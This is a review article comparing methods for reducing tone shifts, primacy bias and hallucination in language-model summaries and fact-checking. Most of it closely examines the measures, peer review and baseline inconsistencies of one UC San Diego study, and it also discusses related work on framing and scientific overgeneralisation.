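# Debiasing methods for language models in summarisation and fact-checking: prompting, reranking and fine-tuning compared

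## How language models distort what they summarise and check

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Such models now summarise product reviews, interviews and documents, and many people ask them whether a claim is true. Their output can be distorted in three ways. Framing change is a difference in overall tone between a summary and its source. Primacy bias is a summary's tendency to draw more on the beginning of the source than on the rest. Hallucination is the production of statements that are false or that the source does not support. Debiasing methods try to reduce these distortions by changing what the model reads, how it picks its words, which of its drafts reaches the reader, or the model itself.

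In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego measured all three distortions and compared 18 methods of reducing them. The paper's July 2025 preprint, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), covers four models. The version published in December 2025 adds two more and reports higher average rates, including a changed tone in 26.42% of summaries.

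### Three distortions

The idea of framing comes from psychology, where Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1981 that people choose differently when the wording of a problem changes but the options stay the same. A summary rewords its source, so it can change the frame without stating anything untrue.

The preprint illustrates this with a review of a Samsung tablet. The buyer calls it fun and useful for the price, likes the apps and the choice of wallpaper, and finds it fast, light and attractive. The buyer also finds 8 GB of storage too little, the extra storage clumsy and the battery weak, and is returning the tablet. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo summarised the review in four sentences. The first half of the opening sentence keeps the praise for customisation and apps, and the rest is complaints and the decision to return the tablet. GPT-4o-mini, which judged tone, labelled the review neutral and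 the summary negative.

The label is debatable, since many shoppers would not call a review neutral when it ends with the buyer returning the product. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* even interprets the same pair the opposite way, saying the summary softened the buyer's disappointment. That reading does not fit well with the four-sentence summary, which drops the praise for speed, weight and looks and keeps nearly every fault.

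If a customer review opens with praise and closes with criticism, a summary with primacy bias repeats the praise and leaves out most of the criticism. The tablet review follows the same order, but its summary dwells on the complaints, most of which come later, so tone and emphasis can go wrong separately.

The problem can grow when a model reads several documents joined end to end. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes how a document's position can affect whether its content reaches the summary. It cites work by Olabisi and Agrawal in which tweets were grouped by dialect and the summaries could favour whichever group came first. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested news articles with the left-leaning, centre or right-leaning one first, and in random order, but the summaries' word overlap with a reference summary typically changed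 by less than 0.02. This suggests that order had little effect on overall quality, but it is weaker evidence about balance, because two summaries can overlap equally with a reference while drawing on different articles.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" for plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. A summary is judged against its source, so if a summary of the tablet review mentioned a cracked screen, that would be a hallucination even if the screen really had cracked, because the review doesn't mention it. In fact-checking, what matters is whether the model's statement is true of the world. ScienceBlog retells an example from the published paper in which a student asks about a real tuition policy at Harvard and the model denies that it exists.

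In Alessa and colleagues' fact-checking test, a model reads a description of a news event and judges whether the event occurred. Some of the events fall after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends. The basic prompt allows only "True" or "False", so a model without the relevant knowledge has to guess. The researchers count its wrong guesses as hallucinations, which is a broader use of the word than many readers would expect.

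Kalai and colleagues trace such guessing to the way developers train and grade models. Most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model scores better by guessing, much as a student does in an exam. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that errors can arise during initial training, later training and use. It also cites 2023 findings that a model may judge a statement by whether it appeared in the training data rather than by the premise in the prompt. A model given a source text may therefore not base its answer on that text.

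Not everyone agrees that all three are faults. In the peer review of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, one reviewer objected that a summariser has to choose what to emphasise, and that a slight change of tone may be reasonable editorial judgement. The researchers replied that they had chosen tasks that leave no room for such judgement, because a summary of a product review should keep the buyer's opinion and all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, since if all parts were equally valid "there would be no point in summarization". The chair seems right. A summary that turns a lukewarm review into a warm one misreports the buyer's opinion, but a summary that favours the opening of a text is at fault only if the rest matters as much, and news articles often put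 the main fact first on purpose.

### The purchase experiment

The same reviewer complained that nobody had shown these changes to affect a reader's decisions, and the preprint contains no test with human readers. The researchers then ran one with 70 people, who read texts about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. According to ScienceBlog, participants chose between two manufacturers of each product. Each text was either an original review with a neutral or negative tone, or a model-written summary whose tone had shifted to positive. Participants chose the product about 84% of the time after reading the summary and about 52% after reading the original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more for it after reading the summary. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

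The abstract of the published paper gives this result as people being "32% more likely" to buy, and news reports repeated the phrase. The 32 is a gap in percentage points, 84 minus 52. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives the unrounded rates, 83.7% and 52.3%, which lie 31.4 points apart. In relative terms the summaries made a purchase about 60% more likely. (The same article wrongly ties the study's 60% hallucination rate to questions about product reviews; those questions concerned news.)

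According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers deliberately chose examples with extreme framing changes, such as negative to positive, so taking the gap as the effect of an ordinary AI summary is a more serious misreading. In the preprint's sample of Amazon reviews, each of the four models turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary only roughly 4% of the time. For every model, the most common shift was from positive to neutral, which would tend to make a product look worse.

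Some of the gap may also come from length, because participants compared full reviews with summaries that were shorter as well as more favourable. Alessa and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the effect grows with the size or frequency of the changes. The experiment does show that a summary with a reversed tone can change what people choose by a wide margin.

In *Does AI-Generated Review Summarization Affect Consumer Purchasing Behavior?*, Wang and Wang studied ordinary review summaries on Amazon, following 3,781 products from February 2023 to February 2024. They used a difference-in-differences model, which compares changes over time between products that gain a feature and products that do not, and found that AI review summaries increased purchases. Their estimate covers accurate and distorted summaries together, so it cannot show how much of the increase, if any, came from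 a shift in tone.

### From prompt to finished draft

Where a remedy could act depends on how a model generates a summary. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes text generation as one small operation that the program repeats many times.

The model receives a prompt, such as a request to summarise a review, followed by the source text. A system prompt often precedes both. This is a standing instruction that sets the model's role and tone, and the user normally does not see it. The instructions and source text together form the context, one long sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

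The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token. In the textbook's illustration, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. A selection rule then picks one token, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by always taking the most probable one, as Alessa and colleagues did in their baseline runs. The program adds the chosen token to the context, and the model computes new probabilities. After "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. These steps repeat until the model produces an end marker or the draft reaches a length limit.

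This loop has no step that compares the draft with the source, so omissions and invented details are not caught unless someone adds a check. Each chosen word also becomes part of the context for the words that follow, so a negative opening phrase can make further negative phrases more likely.

A language model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that turn a context into probabilities. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes the context and the activity inside the network, but not the weights. Only training changes the weights, and it happens before anyone asks for a summary.

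### Where each family of methods acts

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) surveys methods for reducing social bias and groups them by whether they modify the model's inputs, training, behaviour during generation or outputs. The same categories work for methods that correct tone, emphasis and factual error.

| Point of action | Family of methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, before any request | Fine-tuning | Train the model further on pairs of better and worse summaries |
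| Prompt | Instructions | Tell the model to preserve the original sentiment |
| Source text | Splitting or input reordering | Summarise the beginning, middle and end separately |
| Next-word probabilities and choice of word | Decoding-time control | Make negative words less probable |
| Finished drafts | Output reranking | Write several summaries and keep the one with the best score |

The 18 methods in the preprint cover only the middle three rows. Eight work through the prompt, two split the source, two reorder it and six intervene while the model writes. None changes the weights or chooses among finished drafts. A few methods fit more than one row. In Self-Help Debias, for example, the model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, which amounts to running the whole loop again with the draft in the prompt. Retrieval, a common aid in fact-checking, belongs with the source text because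 it adds documents to the model's context.

The families also differ in who can use them. Anyone with access to a chatbot can rewrite a prompt or paste in a text section by section. Decoding-time control requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of closed models restrict. Fine-tuning requires training data and computing power.

### Two meanings of reranking

Researchers use the word "reranking" for two unrelated operations. In the preprint, the "Re-rank" methods change the order of the source before the model summarises it. One method shuffles the sentences at random. The other makes a trial pass to estimate how much weight the model gives each paragraph, then sorts the paragraphs by that estimate. In both cases the model writes a single summary from the rearranged text, so "input reordering" is the clearer name.

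Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, use output reranking, which leaves the source unchanged. One model writes nine summaries of a political viewpoint, and a second scores each for coverage, the degree to which it includes the source's main content, and for faithfulness, the degree to which the source supports what it contains. The researchers then select the summary with the highest score. They also used the scores to rank summaries for fine-tuning a model with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred output in each pair.

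A poor result for input reordering is not evidence against output reranking, or vice versa. Reordering should help mainly when the position of a passage causes the distortion. Reranking can in principle reduce any distortion that the scoring model detects, but it cannot remove a slant that all nine drafts share.

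## How the distortions are measured, and how far the measures can be trusted

Distortions of tone and emphasis have no standard measure, so Alessa and colleagues devised one for each. Their comparison of summarisation methods depends on both measures.

### The texts and the models

The researchers took 1,000 reviews from Amazon's Electronics category and 1,000 interviews from MediaSum, a collection of transcripts from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. They left out texts longer than 4,000 tokens so that each text would fit in every model's context window.

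The preprint covers GPT-3.5-turbo, two of Meta's Llama models (Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. After a reviewer asked why Qwen and Gemma were missing, the researchers added Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

In the baseline runs, each model wrote one summary of at most 500 tokens per text. The model always chose the most probable next word, so a second run would produce the same summary. The rates therefore do not measure how much a model's drafts for the same text might differ.

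Fifteen of the 18 methods apply to summaries. The other three are prompts for fact-checking, which is measured by strict accuracy (the share of claim pairs, one true and one negated, in which the model judges both correctly). The researchers ran the fifteen summary methods on the two Llama models and Phi-3-mini, with both kinds of text, for 90 combinations in total. According to the abstract, the methods were tested across three model families, but the preprint has results for them on only two, Llama and Phi, because GPT-3.5-turbo has only baseline results.

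### Counting changes of tone

GPT-4o-mini, the judge of tone, labels each source positive, negative or neutral, then labels the summary in the same way. The framing-change fraction is the share of texts for which the two labels differ:

$$\text{framing-change fraction} = \frac{\text{number of texts with } f_s \neq f_c}{n}$$

In this formula, n is the number of texts, f_c is the label of the source (the "context"), and f_s is the label of its summary.

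Suppose three of five reviews are positive, one is neutral and one is negative. If the summary of one positive review comes out neutral, the summary of the neutral review comes out negative, and the other three keep their labels, two of the five labels have changed, so the fraction is 40%. A change from positive to neutral counts as much as a change from positive to negative.

### Comparing the beginning with the middle

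The primacy score depends on how much of a summary comes from each part of the source. To estimate this, Alessa and colleagues cut the source into three equal parts and used a model called multilingual-E5 to compute an embedding of each part and of the summary. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.

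A summary counts as biased if its similarity to the beginning, s_b, exceeds its similarity to the middle, s_m, by more than a threshold α, which the researchers set at 0.05:

$$\text{primacy score} = \frac{\text{number of summaries with } s_b - s_m > \alpha}{n}$$

Four invented summaries show how the score works.

| Summary | Beginning | Middle | End | Beginning minus middle | Counts as biased? |
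|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.06 | Yes |
| B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.03 | No |
| C | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.06 | Yes |
| D | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | −0.06 | No |

Two of the four exceed the threshold, so the score is 50%. Summary C counts as biased towards the beginning even though it is closest to the end, because the formula does not include the end.

The researchers also use the average of the three similarities to measure coverage. This measure is rough, because a summary can resemble every part of a review in subject and vocabulary and still leave out the fault that made the buyer return the product.

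### Baseline rates

The six models produced the following rates without any debiasing method. The first four rows come from the preprint, and the last two from Alessa and colleagues' reply to the reviewer.

| Model | Framing change, reviews | Framing change, interviews | Primacy, reviews | Primacy, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | 7.6% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 7.4% | 5.1% |
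| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | 23.7% | 17.6% |

The eight framing rates of the first four models average 21.86%, the figure in the preprint's abstract. Adding the four new rates raises the average to 26.42%, the figure Alessa and colleagues give in the published version. The primacy average rises in the same way, from 5.94% to 10.12%. These calculations match the published averages to two decimal places, so the published version must have kept the original eight baselines, and the two added models account for the whole increase.

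The two newer models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, average 35.5% for framing change and 18.5% for primacy, about three times the primacy rate of the four older models. The researchers told the reviewer that the new results were consistent with the original ones, which is true of the direction of the effects but hardly of their size.

Most of the changes in the preprint are small shifts to or from "neutral". The rest are reversals between positive and negative, which make up 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries and less than 1% of interview summaries. Interviews mostly move between neutral and negative, in both directions, so a rate of 22% doesn't mean that the model makes 22% of interviews more negative.

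### Sampling error

Another thousand reviews would have given slightly different rates. For a rate p measured on n texts, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.145 \times 0.855}{1000}} \approx 0.011$$

for Llama-3-8B's rate of 14.5% on reviews. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, which is roughly 2 percentage points, so it runs from about 12.3% to 16.7%. The rates of GPT-3.5-turbo and both Llama models on reviews lie close enough together to differ by chance alone. Phi-3-mini's 34.5% clearly does not belong with them.

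The same arithmetic applies to small improvements. The preprint presents Weighted Token Decoding as the most effective remedy for framing change. The method makes negative words less probable as the model writes. On Llama-3-8B, it lowered the rate of framing change on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference of nine reviews in a thousand. Between two independent samples of this size, a gap of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance.

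A comparison on the same reviews can be more precise, because some of the chance variation cancels out. Even then, a net gain of nine would be statistically significant under McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, only if no more than 21 reviews had changed status, counting changes in both directions. Alessa and colleagues do not report how many did.

### The reviewers' objections

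Three reviewers gave the paper overall scores of 2, 3 and 4. All but one of their objections are about how the distortions were counted. The other is that a change of emphasis may be sound editing, and so perhaps should not count as a distortion.

One reviewer pointed out that many texts mix praise and criticism, while the judge has to choose a single label. In reply, Alessa and colleagues disclosed the prompt, which asks the judge to classify the framing as positive, negative or neutral and to answer only with the label. They said the measure is meant to capture broad shifts and left finer analysis to future work. The objection is stronger than this reply allows, because nearly all the measured changes are between "neutral" and another label, and mixed texts lie near that boundary. A review with four compliments and four complaints might receive any of the three labels, and a small change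 of wording in its summary could change the label the summary receives.

Another reviewer objected to using one language model to judge others, since a model with the same blind spots might miss the same faults. The researchers replied that they had chosen a different and stronger model than those under test, and had checked it. They had three candidate judges guess the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews. They counted one and two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four and five as positive. GPT-4o-mini matched the buyer's rating in 92% of cases, GPT-4-turbo in 91% and GPT-3.5-turbo in 89%. The area chair had no objection in principle to using a model as judge, provided that the researchers follow good practice and are open about it.

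The check that produced the 92% figure covers only part of the judge's work. It used only reviews, although the judge also labels summaries and interviews, and it required a star rating instead of the label used in the experiment. Most Amazon reviews are favourable, so a judge can score well overall and still be poor at recognising neutral texts.

The framing measure also uses the judge twice for each text, so errors can accumulate. If the judge mislabels 8% of texts, and its errors on a review and on the summary are independent, both labels will be right in about 85% of cases (0.92 × 0.92). If every summary also keeps its source's tone exactly, the labels will differ in nearly all the remaining 15%. The measured rate would then be about 15% with no real change of tone, which is roughly the rate for the two Llama models on reviews.

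The true error is probably smaller. An ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary, and the judge may give both the same wrong label. Some buyers also give star ratings that do not match what they wrote, so part of the measured error comes from the ratings rather than the judge. Nobody has measured how much of the baseline is noise. A few hundred pairs of sources and summaries labelled by people would help greatly in estimating it.

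Two reviewers asked why the primacy score leaves out the end of the text. Alessa and colleagues replied that they left it out on purpose, to separate a preference for the beginning from a preference for the end (recency bias), and that they report similarity to the end separately. The average similarities to the end are nearly the same as those to the middle, so summaries like C in the example above cannot be common enough to dominate. The area chair still recommended that they either analyse recency as well or limit the paper to primacy.

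The researchers conceded that the threshold of 0.05 was "a simple heuristic" and listed it as a limitation. In the baselines of the six models, the average gap between beginning and middle ranges from 0.001 to 0.028, so the threshold picks out only summaries whose gap is well above average. The preprint's full results include a second primacy column, described only as the share of summaries with primacy bias, with values from 56% to 86%. This is probably the same comparison without the threshold. If so, whether primacy bias appears rare or typical depends on the threshold chosen.

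The summaries' similarity scores for the three parts of the source text overlap so much that a reviewer doubted whether the effect was real. The researchers responded with paired t-tests, which compare each summary's similarity to the beginning with its similarity to the middle, and found a significant difference for all five open models on both kinds of text (p < 0.001). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not establish that position is the cause. The opening of a review often names the product and gives the verdict, so any good summary will resemble it. A stronger test reorders the same material and checks whether the summary's emphasis changes with the order. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* does this for sets of articles.

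The last major objection was that the study has no human baseline. If people also change the tone of one in five reviews they summarise, the models' rate is not unusual. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say whether models do better or worse than people. They wrote that they aimed to inform decisions about deployment, and that companies use models at a scale where human summarisers are not an option. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether a tool is good enough, but we still don't know how far a debiasing method could lower the rate, since any forty-word summary has to leave something out.

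### A benchmark with human-written summaries

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) makes such a comparison for news. Its benchmark, FIFO, contains 15,499 summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from early models such as GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Claude. The articles come from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary written by a person. Summarising an article in one sentence forces the writer, human or machine, to choose what to emphasise.

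FIFO uses "framing" to mean more than a change of tone. A summary is "Framed" if it presents the article through a recognisable interpretive lens, for example by selective emphasis, evaluative wording or the assignment of blame. In one example, the human-written sentence reports a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold as burgers and sausages in South Africa. In a model's version, the country is "hit by a growing scandal". Both sentences can fit the facts, and a judge of tone might well label both negative.

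A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo) labelled each summary by majority vote. A linguistics expert then labelled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Agreement between the jury and the expert was 0.616 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Pastorino and Moosavi then used the expert labels to correct the jury's totals. The experts considered 77.8% of the summaries that the jury labelled Framed to be framed, and 16.3% of those it labelled Not Framed. Each summary therefore adds 0.778 or 0.163 to its system's framing total, instead of 1 or 0. If the jury labels 40 of 100 summaries Framed, the corrected rate is (40 × 0.778 + 60 × 0.163) / 100, or about 41%. This correction is the main advantage over the framing-change fraction, which does not correct for the judge's errors.

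The human writers' framing rate was about 53% in political news and 31% in health and science. Larger models such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama often exceeded the human rate, and in political news almost all of them did. Smaller models often stayed below it, but Pastorino and Moosavi attribute this partly to summaries too poor to convey any interpretation, so a low framing rate is not necessarily a sign of quality. Models fine-tuned on XSum had rates between 8 and 19 percentage points lower than their base versions (95% confidence interval).

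The comparison is limited because the correction is based on model-written summaries, and the jury may err at a different rate on human prose. The correction also uses the same two weights for all 27 systems, so it will be wrong for a system whose style leads the jury to make more mistakes. Every corrected rate must lie between 16.3% and 77.8%, which makes the systems look more alike than they do in the jury's raw labels.

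Subtracting FIFO's rates from the 21.86% reported by Alessa and colleagues would not show how much of it is excess. FIFO labels the summary itself, so a faithful summary of a slanted article can count as framed, whereas the framing-change fraction would record no change. Zero is still an unrealistic target for summaries of this kind, given the human rates.

### A problem in the results for the fifteen methods

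In the preprint's full results, 89 of the 90 combinations of method, model and text type have a worse primacy score than the baseline, which no reviewer pointed out. The exception is Mirostat Decoding, which adjusts the randomness of word choice, on Phi-3-mini's review summaries. Its score is 4.2% against a baseline of 5.4%, a difference within sampling error.

Most of these methods are meant to reduce primacy bias. One or two might well backfire, but it is hard to believe that almost all of them did, including a plain request to cover the whole text. Alessa and colleagues treat the worse scores as a trade-off for better coverage, since average similarity to the source also rises. But coverage rises with every prompt method, for all three models and both kinds of text. Llama-3-8B's results on reviews show how uniform the shift is.

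| Run on Amazon reviews | Beginning | Middle | End | Primacy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, baseline | 0.855 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 7.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Self-Awareness Prompt | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 22.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Chain-of-Thought | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 22.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Cloze-Style Prompt | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 21.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, Cognitive Counterfactual | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 22.5% |
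| Llama-3-8B, Self-Help Debias | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0.879 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, baseline | 0.921 | 0.896 | 0.893 | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B, baseline | 0.924 | 0.896 | 0.892 | 23.7% |

The five prompts range from adding a short warning about bias to making the model revise its own draft, so they are unlikely to have all shifted the similarities to almost exactly the same values. A simpler explanation is that all five runs share some condition that the baseline run lacked. The baselines of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, which use no debiasing method, also resemble the treated runs and are quite unlike the older baselines.

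The difference may come from the sample of reviews. According to the preprint, the researchers drew 1,000 Amazon reviews at random. In their later reply to the reviewers, Alessa and colleagues wrote that they had selected the 1,000 longest, because primacy bias is stronger in long texts. The accompanying statistics give a mean length of 2,180 and a minimum of 790, apparently in tokens. The preprint illustrates framing change with a tablet review of only about 220 words, which is too short for that sample. So the researchers may have measured the first baselines on ordinary reviews and other runs on very long ones.

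A different sample of reviews cannot fully explain the jump, because the same jump appears in the interviews. Llama-3-8B's primacy score on the interviews rises from 4.0% at baseline to between 19.0% and 20.2% with the five prompts, even though both accounts describe the interviews as a random sample.

Summary length could account for both. A longer summary has room for more of each part of the source, which would raise its similarity to all three. The newer models may write more by default, which would explain why their baselines resemble the treated runs. Alessa and colleagues capped all summaries at 500 tokens but do not report their actual lengths. Their list of prompts also omits the one for the baseline summaries, so a difference in wording is possible too. A processing fault, such as leaving part of the source text in the output, would have a similar effect.

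The t-tests in the reply add to the suspicion that the researchers had more than one set of baseline runs. In the preprint, Phi-3-mini's interview summaries have an average similarity of 0.828 to the beginning and 0.827 to the middle. Allowing for rounding, the average gap is at most 0.002, but the gap exceeds 0.05 in 4.9% of the summaries. With such a small average gap and so much spread, a paired t-test on 1,000 summaries cannot yield a t value above about 6, but the t value in the reply is 19.9.

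The averages in the published version show that it kept the old baselines. If the newer models' baselines were measured under different conditions, part of the rise from 21.86% to 26.42% is due to those conditions rather than the models. The comparison of methods would be sound only if the researchers had rerun all fifteen under the conditions of the original baselines, and the published abstract doesn't mention a rerun.

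Until someone repeats the experiment with one sample and a fixed summary length, comparing methods with each other is safer than comparing any of them with the baseline. For Llama-3-8B on reviews, for example, shuffling the sentences gives a primacy score of 11.5% and the Self-Awareness Prompt gives 22.9%. That gap is much too large to be sampling error, although the two methods may produce summaries of different lengths.

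The framing results need the same caution. On reviews, all five prompts raise Llama-3.2-3B's rate of framing change by 8 to 9 percentage points and lower Phi-3-mini's by 9 to 12. Phi-3-mini's apparent improvement may come largely from its unusual baseline of 34.5%, which is more than twice that of either Llama model. With the prompts, its rates are 23% to 26%, close to Llama-3.2-3B's rates with the same prompts.

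## Prompt instructions for balanced summaries

Asking for a balanced summary is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, and it changes only the prompt. Alessa and colleagues tested five prompting methods. Three produce the finished summary in one pass, and two have the model write a draft and then revise it.

### The five prompts

| Method | Task given to the model | Passes | Mentions tone? |
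|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Awareness Prompt | Act as an unbiased summariser, avoid framing bias, don't omit the middle, keep the original sentiment | 1 | Yes |
| Chain-of-Thought | Describe the beginning, middle and end in detail, then summarise | 1 | No |
| Cloze-Style Prompt | Fill in blanks labelled beginning, middle and end, then summarise | 1 | No |
| Cognitive Counterfactual | Write a draft, imagine how primacy, recency or framing bias would distort it, then write a summary that avoids these distortions | 2 | Yes |
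| Self-Help Debias | Write a draft, criticise its coverage, then rewrite it with equal coverage and the original sentiment | At least 2 | Yes |

The Self-Awareness Prompt is based on research in psychology. Mair and Shepperd reported in 2014 that making people aware of anchoring, the influence of the first number they see, reduces it. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024), Echterhoff and colleagues tested remedies for cognitive bias on language models, using 13,465 prompts about decisions. Alessa and colleagues cite that work as a source for both the warning and the self-revision, and apply them to summaries.

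The preprint gives two wordings of the warning, one against omitting "the middle" and the other against omitting any portion of the text. It reports only one set of results, so the difference between the wordings remains untested.

A weakness of Self-Help Debias is that its rewrite prompt contains the draft but not the source. If the draft summary of a tablet review has dropped the praise for speed and weight, the model cannot restore it, and it must judge the "original sentiment" from a draft that may already have changed it. Cognitive Counterfactual avoids this problem because its last prompt includes the source along with the draft and the list of imagined distortions.

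### Effects on tone

The preprint reports these rates of framing change for the three treated models.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, reviews | Llama-3-8B, reviews | Phi-3-mini, reviews | Llama-3.2-3B, interviews | Llama-3-8B, interviews | Phi-3-mini, interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.9% | 14.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 21.9% | 26.2% |
| Self-Awareness Prompt | 24.0% | 15.2% | 25.5% | 20.9% | 21.0% | 24.9% |
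| Chain-of-Thought | 23.6% | 15.3% | 23.9% | 22.6% | 22.5% | 26.0% |
| Cloze-Style Prompt | 23.8% | 15.2% | 24.7% | 22.6% | 21.9% | 25.9% |
| Cognitive Counterfactual | 23.7% | 14.7% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 25.5% |
| Self-Help Debias | 23.0% | 15.2% | 22.8% | 23.6% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

On reviews, the choice of model matters far more than the choice of prompt. Every prompt helps Phi-3-mini, harms Llama-3.2-3B and leaves Llama-3-8B within a percentage point of its baseline. The gains and losses nearly cancel across the three models, so the prompts average between 20.3% and 21.6%, compared with 21.3% for the baseline.

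Alessa and colleagues write that light prompts such as these change the rate by only a few points in most settings. That is true of 20 of the 30 combinations of prompt, model and text type. The rate changed much more in the other ten, which all involve Llama-3.2-3B or Phi-3-mini on reviews.

On interviews, no prompt changes a rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. The Self-Awareness Prompt lowers it slightly for all three models. The researchers highlight the drop for Llama-3-8B, from 21.9% to 21.0%, as the best result for that model, but a difference of nine interviews in a thousand could easily be due to chance.

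How the prompts compare with the other ten summary methods depends on the type of text. For all three models, each of the five prompts has a lower rate of framing change on interviews than every method that splits the source, reorders it or controls word choice. On reviews with Llama-3.2-3B, the order is almost reversed, and only random shuffling of the sentences does worse than the prompts. An instruction therefore looks like the least harmful option for interviews but may be a poor choice for reviews.

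Revising a draft improves summaries only a little over one-pass prompts. The two methods that revise have the lowest rates for Phi-3-mini on reviews, about 2 points below the average of the one-pass prompts. For the two Llama models, the difference on reviews is half a point or less, and Llama-3.2-3B's revised summaries of interviews do slightly worse than its one-pass summaries.

### Why five prompts score alike

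For any one model and type of text, the five rates differ by at most 2.7 points. If the models acted on the exact wording, the three prompts that mention tone should do better than the two that don't. They do better on average in all six columns of the table, but only by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

One explanation is that small models have a default way of summarising that these instructions barely change. The researchers' settings would strengthen this tendency, because the model always chose the most probable next word. An instruction could therefore change the output only if it made a different word the most probable.

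If so, a plain request under the same conditions would have produced roughly the treated rates. Phi-3-mini's improvement and Llama-3.2-3B's deterioration would then both come from running the baselines under different conditions, as the jump in the similarity scores also suggests.

The results for Self-Help Debias support this reading. Llama-3-8B's review summaries show the same jump in similarity to the source with this method as with the other four prompts. A rewrite made from the draft alone can't add content from the source, and rewording could hardly produce such a rise. The drafts must therefore already have resembled the source more than the baseline summaries did, unless the model's criticism of the draft brought in missing material.

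The method's rewrites had a limit of 300 tokens, compared with 500 for ordinary summaries. Longer summaries can explain the higher similarity only if the extra length fitted within 300 tokens.

The results for the two Llama models are harder to explain. Their baselines on reviews were nearly equal, so a change of conditions should have raised both rates, but only the smaller model's rose. Perhaps the conditions became harder, but the prompts helped the larger model enough to make up for it.

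Averages can also hide differences between the summaries. Two prompts could change the tone of different reviews and still produce the same rate. The scores therefore show only that none of the five prompts had a clear advantage on these measures, not that they produced the same summaries.

### Asking for accuracy

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee directly tested how a prompt instruction affects summaries. They studied overgeneralisation, in which a summary states a broader conclusion than the source supports. For example, "the drug reduced pain in these 40 patients" might become "the drug reduces pain". This is a failure of faithfulness that a judge of tone could miss, since both sentences are positive.

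Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes a study by Peters and Chin-Yee of almost 5,000 summaries from ten prominent models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and Llama. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models asked for accuracy were twice as likely to overgeneralise as models asked for a simple summary. Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases even when asked for accuracy.

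The models' odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times those of human writers (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science reported that models were five times more likely than experts to oversimplify, but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. If human summaries overgeneralised 10% of the time, the models would do so about 35% of the time, which is three and a half times as often. The "twice as likely" figure for the accuracy prompt may also be an odds ratio, though the direction of the effect is clear either way.

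It is not established why a request for accuracy would backfire. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) mentions a tendency to fixate on "pink elephants". People told not to think of a pink elephant immediately think of one, and an instruction not to exaggerate likewise puts exaggeration into the model's context. The request might also call up the confident style of an authoritative text, with fewer qualifications.

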